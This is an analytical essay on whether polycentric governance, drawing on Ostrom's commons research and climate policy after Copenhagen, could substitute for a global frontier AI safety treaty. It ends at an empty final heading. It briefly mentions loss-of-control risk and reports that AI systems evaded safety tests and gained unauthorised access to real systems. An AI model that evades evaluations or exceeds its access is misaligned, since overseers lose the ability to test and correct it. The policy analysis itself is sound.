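# Whether polycentric governance can substitute for a global AI safety agreement

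## What polycentric governance is

Polycentric governance is an arrangement in which many largely independent decision centres make rules on the same problem and take account of each other. The centres can be states, cities, companies, standards bodies or coalitions, and no single body is in charge of them all. Three American scholars introduced the idea in 1961 to describe city government. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize in economics in 2009, applied it to shared fisheries, forests and irrigation canals, and then to climate change.

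Some people now propose polycentric governance for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The main worries about such models are three severe risks. The first is misuse, such as using a model to break into computer networks or get help with a biological weapon. The second is loss of control, in which a model pursues aims that its developers never intended and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. The third is destabilising competition, in which companies or states skimp on safety or act rashly because they fear that a rival will get ahead. All three risks cross borders, so the obvious remedy is a global AI safety agreement, meaning a binding accord that includes at least the United States and China and limits the development of the most capable AI or sets conditions on it. While such an agreement is out of reach, supporters of polycentric governance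 propose managing with many separate arrangements, as climate policy largely did after the Copenhagen summit of 2009.

### Public goods and free riders

Suppose one flood bank protects ten farms equally, and every $100 spent on it prevents $300 of damage, or $30 per farm. Paying $100 then leaves a farmer $70 worse off than not paying, whatever the neighbours do. If all ten pay, each ends up $200 ahead, but a farmer who doesn't pay while the other nine do ends up $270 ahead. If every farmer reasons this way, nobody pays and the bank fails.

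Economists call the flood bank a public good because nobody can exclude a farm from its protection, and protecting one farm leaves no less for the others. Enjoying the protection without paying is called free riding. A fishery is a common-pool resource, or commons, because keeping boats out is hard but a fish that one boat lands is gone for the others. The atmosphere fits either description. Elinor Ostrom's *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009) treats averting climate change as a public good, while Paavola's *Climate Change* (2011) treats the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases as a common-pool resource that people overuse. Safety from frontier AI looks more like the flood bank. If one developer holds back a dangerous model, everybody is safer, including a competitor that holds nothing back and takes the developer's customers.

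The conventional conclusion, which Ostrom connected with Garrett Hardin's essay on the tragedy of the commons (1968) and Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), was that people in this position will not solve the problem themselves, so an outside authority has to change their incentives. For a global problem, that seems to call for global action. This prediction depends on the strong assumptions that the players know all the payoffs, choose independently and at the same time, never talk to each other, and have nobody to enforce a bargain. Much of Ostrom's work showed how people behave when those assumptions fail.

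### From city services to the commons

The word "polycentric" came out of an argument about American cities. In the 1950s, a metropolitan area typically had many governments of different sizes, and reformers wanted to merge them. Vincent Ostrom (a political scientist and Elinor Ostrom's husband), Tiebout and Warren (1961) described the reformers' view that this "crazy-quilt pattern" of authorities should be replaced by one dominant centre, nicknamed "Gargantua". Ostrom and his colleagues disagreed, because public services work best at different scales and residents can learn about their own town by seeing how the next one handles a problem.

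Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues later tested the reformers' belief on police departments in Indianapolis and other cities. *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy* (Cole, 2015) recounts that large consolidated departments often performed worse than smaller ones. But metropolitan areas did better when only a few producers supplied radio communication and crime laboratories. The right size therefore depends on the service.

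Researchers then asked the same question about natural resources. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) compared 97 irrigation systems owned by Nepalese farmers with 21 owned by the government. The government had built with concrete and steel, the farmers with mud, stone and trees. Yet at the tail end of the canals, where water arrives last, the farmers' systems reached a cropping intensity of 237%, against 182% for the government's (100% means that all the land grows crops for one full season). Ostrom also summarised a study of 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries, which found that regular monitoring by the local group did more for the forest than social ties, dependence on the forest or formal organisation.

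Central authorities have made some large mistakes. In the late 1980s, Canada's government relied on a flawed model of its northern cod stock and dismissed local fishers' warnings, and the stock collapsed in 1992. Local control can fail too, and Ostrom thought that good policies and disasters occur at every scale.

### Eight design principles

With a growing collection of case studies in hand, Ostrom's group looked for the rules that successful communities had in common. They did not find any specific ones. What the long-lasting systems shared was more general, and Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, set it out as eight design principles. In plain words, and with the small refinements that other scholars have since made:

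1. Everybody knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people bear costs in proportion to what they gain.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors watch both the users and the resource, and the monitors are users themselves or answer to users.
5. Penalties start small and grow for people who keep breaking the rules.
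6. Users and officials have a quick, cheap way to settle disputes.
7. The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, smaller units' rules fit inside larger ones, so that each level handles what the level below cannot. This is called nesting.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) tested Ostrom's design principles in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, coding 91 studies and 77 individual cases. A case supported a principle if the principle was present and the resource was in good order, or if the principle was absent and management was failing. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones. Nesting had the weakest statistical support and was the only principle not significant at the 5% level, though it was significant at 10%.

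That is good support for a social theory, but it has two limits. All the cases concern communities that manage a natural resource, so they provide little evidence about rival states. And a plan to combine company, national and international rules on AI depends most on nesting.

### When a commons is easier to govern

The principles describe institutions. A separate list, from Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, describes the circumstances in which institutions have a fair chance:

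- **Cheap monitoring.** People can watch the resource and its use, and can check and understand the information, at fairly low cost. Trees are easier than fish, and lakes easier than rivers.
- **Moderate change.** The resource, the number of users, the technology and the economy do not change too fast.
- **Frequent contact.** People meet face to face and belong to dense social networks, which builds trust and makes cheating easier to notice.
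- **Easy exclusion.** The community can keep outsiders away from the resource at fairly low cost. Newcomers add pressure and often do not understand the rules.
- **Support for enforcement.** The users themselves back effective monitoring and punishment.

Dietz and colleagues noted that few places meet all five conditions, so governance can still work when one or two are missing. Institutions can sometimes create a missing condition. Radios and mobile phones let fishers report unauthorised boats, and barbed wire made it cheap to enforce property rights on grazing land. For larger problems, they recommended structured discussion between scientists, users and the interested public, institutions nested at several levels, and a mix of rule types, since people who can evade one type of rule may find it harder to evade several.

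They were "guardedly optimistic" about oceans and climate, but said the principles were less well tested at regional and global scale. One of their main examples of global success was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty that slowed and then roughly halted the build-up of ozone-destroying chemicals in the atmosphere. This example shows that a global commons can be governed, but it does not support the idea of doing without a global agreement.

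### Fragmentation and regime complexes

A polycentric system needs more than many rule-makers. In *Polycentricity*, a decade after the 1961 article, Vincent Ostrom recalled that the article had used "polycentric" to mean many centres of decision making that were formally independent of each other. The article treated it as a question of fact whether such centres work together as a system. That depends on whether they respond to each other by competing, by making contracts and cooperating, or by turning to some common mechanism when they clash. In a later essay he added that the centres make these adjustments within a general system of rules.

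Suppose that twenty governments each pass a law on testing AI models. This is polycentric governance if they copy what works, accept each other's test results and settle disputes in a way that all of them recognise. The same twenty laws would produce fragmentation if officials in each country ignored the others, rejected foreign test results and had nowhere to take a dispute.

Definitions of polycentric governance differ on whether it requires common rules. Elinor Ostrom's 2010 definition, which Jordan, Huitema and colleagues (2018) took as their starting point in *Governing Climate Change*, requires only several authorities at different scales, each with considerable independence to make rules in its own domain. AI governance plausibly meets that test already. But Jordan and colleagues noted that most definitions also refer to overarching rules, which settle disputes and stop any one actor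 from becoming too dominant. These need not come from international law. A national framework law can supply them inside one country, but not between the United States and China. Anyone who proposes polycentric governance in this stricter sense as a replacement for a global agreement therefore has to explain where the common rules between those two countries would come from.

A "regime complex", an idea the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor applied to climate policy in 2011, is narrower than a polycentric system. Jordan and colleagues describe regime complexes as interlocking networks of international agreements and international organisations. Cole gives an earlier definition, from work on plant genetic resources: a collection of partly overlapping regimes with no hierarchy among them. Neither a regime complex nor a polycentric system has a single centre, but a polycentric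 system also includes cities, companies and non-governmental organisations. An AI company's own safety policy would therefore count as part of a polycentric system but not as part of a regime complex.

### Taking the idea to a global problem

Most of Ostrom's evidence came from small places. *Governing the Commons* covers only resources that lay within one country and on which between 50 and 15,000 people depended heavily for their income. She chose them because the process that interested her was easier to see there, much as a biologist chooses a simple organism to study. She also left out situations in which users can do major harm to outsiders. This seriously limits how well her evidence applies to AI, since most of what people fear from AI is harm to outsiders.

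The behavior of national governments also mattered to the communities in these studies. National governments can give local agreements legal standing and help enforce them, or they can undermine them, as Ostrom and colleagues observed in 1999. No government has authority over both the United States and China. The same article listed further reasons to expect trouble at the global level. There are more participants and more cultural differences, and global resources affect one another. Change is faster, so past lessons go out of date. A treaty binds only states that consent to it, which allows some to hold out for special privileges. There is also only one globe to experiment with, so people can't move on after a failure as a village that ruined its pasture once could.

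Ostrom applied the idea to climate partly because decades of negotiation had not produced reductions that were efficient, fair and enforceable, and she thought that waiting longer might rule out action in time. She also argued that cutting emissions brings benefits at several scales. A family that insulates its house saves on heating, and a city that burns less fuel has cleaner air, even if nobody else acts. People would also learn which policies work from many separate efforts. And people more readily accept the burden of cutting emissions if they trust that others are accepting it too. She thought this trust would be easier to build in small and medium-sized units, linked by information and monitoring, than through a single global policy.

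Global schemes also had problems. Under the Clean Development Mechanism of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, industrialised countries could buy credits for emission cuts in developing countries. Credits for destroying HFC-23, an industrial gas, became so valuable that manufacturers produced the gas to destroy it. Buyers paid more than €4.7 billion for cuts that should have cost about €100 million.

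The argument from local benefits probably applies least well to AI. A company that delays a profitable model may protect its reputation or avoid a lawsuit, but it gets no equivalent of the lower heating bill that comes from saving energy. Even for climate, Paavola judged that voluntary schemes are likely to work best where cutting emissions saves money, and that states would have to do much of the rest.

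The argument from trust is better supported, though Cole, who favours the polycentric approach, thought that Ostrom had never fully explained how it would improve climate outcomes. Cole argues that people who talk more come to trust each other more, which leads them to cooperate, and that cooperation earns them the reputation on which further trust depends. Laboratory games support the first steps, since players who share a resource overuse it less once they can talk, even when each would still gain by cheating. Cole concedes, however, that the experiments are little guide to how this works at larger scales, especially in international negotiations.

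Ostrom acknowledged that polycentric governance could go wrong in several ways. Emissions may "leak", as when a chemical plant moves from Europe to a country with looser rules. Policies that differ from place to place can shrink the market for a cleaner technology until nobody invests in it. Some governments and firms will free ride. Certifiers may be incompetent. In a sample of 93 Clean Development Mechanism projects, most of the consultants that developers hired to validate the emissions cuts lacked the necessary knowledge.

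Ostrom argued that local and national efforts would achieve some reductions in emissions while global policies evolved. She did not claim that these efforts made global policy unnecessary, and wrote that her criticism of large-scale government was not meant to challenge the need for it. Used this way, polycentric governance is a bridge that reduces risk until an agreement exists. It can also be a complement that helps an agreement work once there is one. A substitute would have to do the agreement's jobs without the agreement, and Ostrom's paper on climate does not claim that polycentric governance can do this.

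## What a global AI safety agreement would have to do

No global AI safety agreement exists, so proposals are the best guide to what one would do. They range from a two-page statement by national leaders to a worldwide halt with inspectors in data centres. How hard an agreement would be to replace depends a good deal on which proposal it follows.

### Four proposals

Researchers have mostly based their proposals on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. They measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Models trained with more compute are usually more capable. A regulator can know the amount of training compute before a model exists, but can test the model's abilities only afterwards. Training a frontier model is also hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies make. Most proposals therefore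 set a FLOP threshold and requirements for any model above it.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and combines their common parts into a "conditional" treaty. A developer could train a model above the threshold only under strict oversight, with audits of the model and of the developer's information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

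The proposals in the review put the compute threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold range. The threshold would have to change over time, because better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less compute, and some researchers want it revised every couple of months. The science behind the audits is also immature, and Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. The treaty would therefore have to settle who carries the burden of proof. Righetti wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a trial of whether non-experts can make a biological weapon with its help. Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that their models are safe. When the tests are inconclusive, which may be often, development continues under Righetti's approach and stops under Miotti and Wasil's.

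Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a system modelled on nuclear governance. States would first regulate their own developers, requiring them to notify the government before a large training run and later to submit risk assessments and accept data centre audits. An International AI Agency would then align and monitor these national regimes. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which would give poorer countries a reason to join. A Secure Chips Agreement would penalise states without a certified regime by barring them from importing advanced chips.

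Belfield thinks the threat of withholding chips is stronger than its nuclear equivalent, because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear export controls cover has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The threat would have little effect on a state that can make its own chips, though, and Belfield concedes that the case is weaker if better algorithms make huge amounts of compute unnecessary. Building the institutions could take years or decades.

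The strictest of the four is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) to be catastrophic if it comes too soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upwards. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Existing AI would stay in use, but companies had already trained models above the limit by 2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

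Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a secret cluster of 16 could reach the approval threshold of 10²² operations in a week but would need about two years of non-stop work to reach the banned level. Because algorithms also improve, the draft would prohibit some AI research as well, and authorities would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues insist on worldwide coverage because they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a pact between the two countries with no global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

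Political leaders have asked for much less. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which appeared on 21 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries when the Dutch government published the call a day later. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not.

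The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise. They also ask United Nations members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, though convening states would not by itself stop a project. Companies and governments could meet the first two requests without a new treaty, so polycentric governance could replace most of the Call fairly easily. Replacing the halt would be far harder. The binding, conditional agreement is the more useful standard because it goes beyond a statement without assuming that governments have decided to stop.

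### The six jobs

The proposals would give an agreement the same six jobs, though with varying force. States need common thresholds to determine when the other duties apply. They also need to know who is building what, since a threshold is of little use if someone can train a model in secret. Belfield would get this information from notifications and a chip registry, while Scher and colleagues would add intelligence agencies, supply-chain records and data on power consumption. States also need independent checks, in which someone other than the developer tests the model or inspects the site.

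The conditional treaty would restrain every capable developer with a pause order, Belfield's scheme by refusing chips, and the draft by Scher and colleagues with a ban. The Call has no equivalent, but it is more specific about incident response, in which countries and companies warn each other of serious failures and act on the warnings. It is also more specific about shared expertise, which Belfield's agency would provide too.

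| Job | Done | Partly done | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common thresholds | Every state with a capable developer uses the same trigger, and a standing body updates it | Several large jurisdictions use triggers so similar that one set of tests satisfies them | Each state sets its own, or states have only promised to agree |
| Knowledge of who builds what | Governments learn of every large training run before it starts, including other governments' runs | Most known developers report their runs, but secret or military projects escape | Governments learn of a model when its developer announces it |
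| Independent checking | Outsiders whom rivals trust test models and inspect sites, and developers cannot refuse | Outsiders test many models, but by invitation or only in friendly countries | Developers check themselves |
| Restraint on every capable developer | Somebody can stop a dangerous project in any country and make the order stick | Enforceable rules cover most leading developers, but at least one can carry on | Restraint is voluntary or absent |
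| Incident response | All states and companies with frontier models report quickly and have a joint plan | Some groups share reports | Others find out from the press, or never |
| Shared expertise | Any state can get competent testing and advice | A network of richer states shares its methods | Each state relies on itself or on the companies |

The Paris Declaration shows how the scoring works. Nine governments, including those of Britain, France, Japan and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026 with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), they will build a common framework for evaluating models, publish their non-sensitive findings in a shared repository and strengthen incident reporting. Developers promise mechanisms for shutting down their own models. Incident response and shared expertise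 would count as partly done once the reporting channels and the repository were running. Restraint would still count as not done, because nobody outside a company could order it to use its shutdown mechanism. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a similar complaint from CeSIA, a French safety group, that the text lacks teeth.

Leading American companies signed the Paris Declaration, although neither the American nor the Chinese government did. Polycentric governance has the advantage that a company can make a commitment that its government will not. This advantage is limited, because the Chinese government cannot learn from a promise by OpenAI what the American government is building.

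The six scores should not be averaged. Shared expertise and fast incident reports make everyone better informed, but doing five of the six jobs may leave most of the worst risk in place if one developer can still build a dangerous system and lose control of it. The jobs also depend on each other. Nobody can restrain a project they don't know about, and information that comes only from the developer may not convince a rival.

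A supporter of polycentric governance could object that a list of jobs drawn mostly from treaty proposals favours treaties. The objection has some merit, because the list leaves out trying different rules in different places and learning which ones work, one of Ostrom's main reasons for favouring many centres. But such learning is a way to do the listed jobs better, so its benefits should be reflected in the scores. The signatories of the Paris Declaration also took on parts of most of these jobs, though they were not writing a treaty.

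### Substitute, complement or bridge

Polycentric governance would have to score "done" on a job to substitute for a global agreement on that job. It would have to score at least "partly done" to serve as a bridge, and it must not make the agreement less likely, as it could if governments cited their voluntary arrangements as proof that they need nothing more. As a complement, it could supply parts that a treaty needs, such as tests developed by national institutes that the treaty's auditors could use.

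Whether polycentric governance can substitute for a global agreement may depend on the task. It could plausibly be a full substitute for sharing expertise, because thirty safety institutes can train each other's staff and lend out their testers without the United States or China signing an agreement. But restraining every capable developer would fail if even one state stayed out.

What a global agreement would have to do can depend on the risk. Small groups that want to misuse AI generally cannot train a frontier model themselves, so they depend on what developers release. Good laws in the few countries where those developers work would do much to prevent this misuse, and shared warnings would help everyone else defend themselves. These measures would work less well for capable models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, because users can remove the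 safeguards.

Loss of control is harder to handle through polycentric governance. It could begin inside any careless developer before a release, so rules about releases would come too late. Restraint and knowing who is building what matter most for this risk. A race between states poses a different problem, because many city ordinances and company policies would do little to ease each government's fear of the other. A narrow deal between the United States and China, with verification that both trusted, might do more than all of them, and it would be closer to a small treaty than to polycentric governance.

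### Why there is no agreement

Washington and Beijing have different reasons for staying out of a global agreement. Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements because it can regulate that industry at home. This explains why Washington would not want to be bound, but not why it would be content to leave China unbound, since American law does not reach Chinese laboratories.

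The United States and China are competing for the lead in AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty they propose would give up the American lead. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, that he hears the American president say that only beating China matters.

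According to Chatham House, China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Inspecting chips instead might avoid part of this objection. But under the chip-based approach of Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, and they concede that verification could leak sensitive information. American companies presumably have similar secrets to protect.

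Chatham House lists obstacles that would remain even if the two governments softened their positions. Companies hold most of the information about their models, and regulators cannot match their spending. Britain promised its safety institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. The United Nations works by consensus, which tends to produce the weakest text that everyone can accept. Governments also disagree about how serious the risks are. Chatham House concludes that a durable system may emerge only after a crisis, when the political harm from doing nothing clearly outweighs the burden of coordinating.

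Pressure for an agreement has grown even without a catastrophe. The signatories of the September Call cited AI systems that had got round safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Stanciuc reported that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, who did not sign the call, wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

Around 1 December 2026, European Union ministers called for a global pact on AI safety after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned about the risks of frontier models. Amodei wanted slower development and proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, limits on using AI to build better AI, and a pause of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a new frontier model. The ministers were less precise, and *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (Charter 97, 2026), a Russian-language summary of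 Politico's reporting, describes several different concerns. Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to initiate an international agreement, and the French minister wanted Europe to do more to shape international rules. The Estonian minister was concerned about AI propaganda and autonomous weapons, while Poland's representative wanted investment and automatic defences against cyberattacks.

That is a call for negotiations, but there is no agreed position yet on what to negotiate. Hungary had come closest to proposing terms in October, when it suggested letting independent experts assess frontier laboratories. Europe also has limited leverage because it has few frontier developers.

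### A treaty can fail too

A fair comparison would set polycentric governance as it exists against a realistic treaty, which would probably start with weak terms. To get both the United States and China to sign, negotiators might set the threshold too high to affect anyone, exempt military projects or leave inspections to a later protocol. The threshold could also go out of date while the parties argued about revising it.

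States also cheat on agreements. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors, and ran a large secret weapons programme for years afterwards. Finke assumes that no signatory could technically shut down another's AI development, and infers that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation would restrain them somewhat, but a government that expected a decisive advantage from cheating might accept the embarrassment.

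Finally, a global agreement would have to account for states that leave. Finke examined treaties on nuclear, biological and naval arms, the ozone layer and climate, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once its purpose was achieved. Most of their provisions on ending cover a state that wants to leave early. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw by citing extraordinary events. North Korea announced that it was doing so, though the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

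Finke recommends that an AI treaty require four months' notice before a member withdraws. A state outside the treaty might obtain enough chips to catch up, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would need to be free to respond in that time. A longer notice period would make the treaty more stable but could put states off joining. Polycentric governance therefore has to match a treaty with some loopholes, a threshold that lags behind the technology, and members who could leave within months.

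## How climate governance changed after Copenhagen

Climate policy is the usual precedent for managing a global risk without a strict global agreement, but it has had a treaty since 1992. That year governments negotiated the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which nearly every state joined. Members promised to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would avoid dangerous interference with the climate. Since 1995 they have met almost every year at summits called COPs (Conferences of the Parties). The convention did not specify how much each country should cut its emissions, and governments have argued about that ever since.

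### The Kyoto model

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave developed countries legally binding emission targets for 2008 to 2012, totaling a cut of 5.2% from 1990 levels. Developing countries, including China, had no such targets. Governments had to report their emissions, expert teams reviewed the reports, and a compliance committee dealt with countries that fell short. People who call the old system "top-down" usually have this model in mind, and it resembles the binding AI agreements that researchers have proposed.

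The Kyoto Protocol was less strict than its reputation suggests. Harro van Asselt and Fariborz Zelli, in their chapter of Jordan, Huitema and colleagues' *Actors and Domains of Governance* (2018), point out that no authority imposed the targets. Governments offered what they were willing to do, and the overall 5.2% target was the sum of their offers. Enforcement was also weak. The compliance system could not stop Canada from falling far behind its target and then withdrawing. The United States, the largest emitter at the time, signed the protocol but never ratified it. A binding AI treaty could be similarly weak if each government accepted only the limits it already meant to respect.

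### Copenhagen and the repair

The Kyoto Protocol's first targets would expire in 2012, and governments went to Copenhagen in December 2009 hoping to agree on what came next. Many wanted a treaty that would bind both the United States and China. Instead, a group of leaders that included the American president and the Chinese premier worked out a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord, at the end of the summit. COP decisions need consensus, and several states objected, so the conference took note of the accord without adopting it.

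The Copenhagen Accord set the aim of keeping warming below 2°C, which the European Union and the Group of 8 had already been promoting, and asked countries to write down their own pledges, which were not negotiated. Van Asselt and Zelli resist calling this a purely "bottom-up" system, because at Cancún a year later governments brought the pledges into the UNFCCC and expanded its reporting and review rules to cover them. This system is known as pledge and review.

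Climate negotiators repaired the damage from Copenhagen in only a year, probably because the underlying treaty had survived. The UN climate convention was still in force, with a secretariat, a practice of national reporting, and another summit already scheduled. If talks on a global AI safety agreement collapsed, negotiators would have no such treaty to fall back on.

Even the most decentralised feature of today's system, the climate target that each country sets for itself, came out of the UN negotiations. One of the two co-chairs of the talks recalled, in an account from IIED (2021), a London research institute, that they had put forward a draft decision at the Warsaw summit of 2013, and that without it there would have been no nationally determined contribution (NDC), as these targets are called. A former chair has some reason to stress what chairs achieve, but the NDC still depended on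 a decision that all the parties adopted together.

### What the Paris Agreement fixes and what it leaves open

In December 2015 governments adopted the Paris Agreement, which extended pledge and review to all its members. The members share the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country picks its own target and methods.

| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
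|---|---|---|
| Who has a target | Developed countries | Every member |
| Who sets it | Governments make offers and negotiate | Each government, for itself |
| Must a country reach it? | Yes | No |
| What else must a country do? | Report emissions and accept review | Submit a new target every five years, pursue policies to meet it, report, and follow common accounting rules |
| Timetable | Fixed periods, the first from 2008 to 2012 | Five-year cycles with no end date |

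Under the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, a country that promises to cut its emissions by 40% but manages 25% has not broken the treaty, provided that it pursued policies meant to reach its target. It would break the treaty if it never submitted another target. The next target should also be more ambitious than the last, though the agreement uses "will" for this and the stronger "shall" for submitting a target.

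Under the accounting rules, if one country pays for a project abroad and counts the emissions reduction towards its own target, the host country cannot count it too. Every NDC goes into a public registry. Every five years, starting in 2023, a global stocktake compares countries' combined progress with the shared goal, and governments are supposed to use the result when they set their next targets.

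The reviews are lenient. Van Asselt and Zelli note that many developing countries lack the capacity to report fully, and that reviewers often avoid judging a country's performance because governments would find it too political. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) reports that most countries submitted their third round of NDCs significantly late, several had submitted nothing by the 2025 summit, and the targets were collectively too weak to meet the treaty's goal. Even so, IISD's *Challenging COP 30 talks elude consensus on fossil fuels, deforestation* says that worries about "top down" rules were straining the negotiations at that summit.

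A global AI safety agreement would have to do six jobs. A treaty modeled on the Paris Agreement would be best at tracking who builds what, because every member would have to report in a common format. It would be worst at restraining members, since nobody can order a member of the Paris Agreement to cut its emissions.

### What grew around the treaty

National laws are the easiest part of decentralised climate governance to count. *Emergence of polycentric climate governance and its future prospects* (Jordan, Huitema and colleagues, 2015) cites a database that listed 487 climate laws and policies in 66 countries in 2013, up from 40 in 1997. Governments were adopting about 30 a year, and developing countries, which had no Kyoto targets, were especially active. These figures don't measure how strong the laws and policies were, and another study the paper cites found that non-binding strategies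 were spreading much faster than binding laws.

Schemes that cross borders are harder to count, partly because researchers disagree about which ones to include. One early database covered sixty. Most such schemes date from after 2005, when the European Union opened its carbon market and a group of large cities founded the network now called C40. Many of them mainly share information or train people. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition grew quickly. The United States, Bangladesh, Ghana and a few other countries launched it with the UN Environment Programme in 2012 to reduce short-lived pollutants such as methane and soot, and by 2013 it had 43 states and 53 other partners.

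The founders of several later schemes tied them to the UN talks. At the 2017 COP, Britain and Canada launched the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members promise to stop burning coal for electricity. The Science Based Targets initiative assesses companies' climate targets against the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement. Before the 2021 COP, the UN's envoy for climate finance helped to set up the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, a coalition of banks, insurers and investors. The UN also keeps a public register of promises by cities and companies, and the decision that adopted the Paris Agreement created two "high-level champions" to encourage more of them.

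Other treaties and UN agencies also regulated some greenhouse gas emissions. In 2011 the International Maritime Organization adopted a mandatory efficiency standard for new ships. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, had helped countries pay to replace ozone-destroying chemicals, but some of the replacements were powerful greenhouse gases. The protocol's members agreed in 2007 and 2016 to phase those out too. One decision centre adjusted to the problems of another, as the theory of polycentric governance predicts, and governments made the adjustment by amending a binding treaty.

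An arrangement that competed with the UN talks did worse. The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, a technology pact whose members included the United States and China, had no binding targets and no longer exists. Some observers saw it as a rival to Kyoto. A single case is weak evidence, but this is the closest climate policy has come to a voluntary deal among the main powers that bypassed the global treaty.

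### From one centre to many?

Climate governance has become more polycentric, as Jordan and colleagues accept. Self-set targets replaced negotiated ones, and far more organisations now take part. But the failure at Copenhagen cannot have started the trend, because national laws and cross-border schemes were already multiplying before 2009, while Kyoto was in force. The common summary of this history as a move from treaty-centric to polycentric governance therefore gets the timing wrong.

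It also exaggerates how centralised the old system was and how decentralised the new one is. Cole treats the UNFCCC as "monocentric", or single-centred. Van Asselt and Zelli reject that label and describe the climate regime as a hybrid from the start, in which elements such as non-binding pledges gradually became more prominent. After 2015, the Paris Agreement, a treaty with nearly universal membership, supplied the common goal, the accounting rules and the calendar. It requires every member to produce a target, whereas only developed countries had targets under Kyoto, so in that respect it reaches further.

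A defender of the polycentric reading could argue that cities, companies and national governments would have acted without the treaty, for reasons including the local benefits that Ostrom stressed and the chance to sell new technology. The number of cross-border schemes also grew while many people were losing patience with the UN talks, which suggests that some founders saw the schemes as a way round the treaty. But states or international organisations such as the World Bank started about a third of the schemes in one database, and the political scientist Thomas Hickmann argues that cross-border schemes depend on an international framework created by governments. Van Asselt and Zelli conclude that the treaty had at least some influence on action elsewhere, but that nobody has established how much.

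Climate governance offers limited evidence for AI because no one knows what would have happened without a climate treaty. The UN climate convention came into force in 1994, before most climate laws and schemes existed, and has remained in place since. The climate record is therefore evidence that decentralised action can work alongside a treaty, but not that it can work without one.

Climate policy offers good evidence that polycentric governance can complement a global agreement, some evidence that it can serve as a bridge to one, and almost no evidence that it can substitute for one. The evidence for a bridge is that the voluntary pledges of 2009 and 2010 filled the gap until 2015 and did not stop governments from reaching the Paris Agreement. Scholars of polycentric climate governance were themselves wary of treating it as a substitute. A few months before the Paris summit, Jordan and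 colleagues wrote that it was far too early to judge how well the new forms of governance performed, and that any let-up in the diplomacy would be "extremely unfortunate".

Copying the Paris Agreement for frontier AI would therefore require the United States and China to sign an agreement. Each might set its own safety rules for developers, publish them in a common format, report on large training runs and submit stronger rules every few years. Such an accord might be easier to negotiate than a cap on training because it would not directly restrain anyone. But it would itself be a global agreement, though a weak one, and governments have not reached even that.

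### The American exit and the Antalya summit

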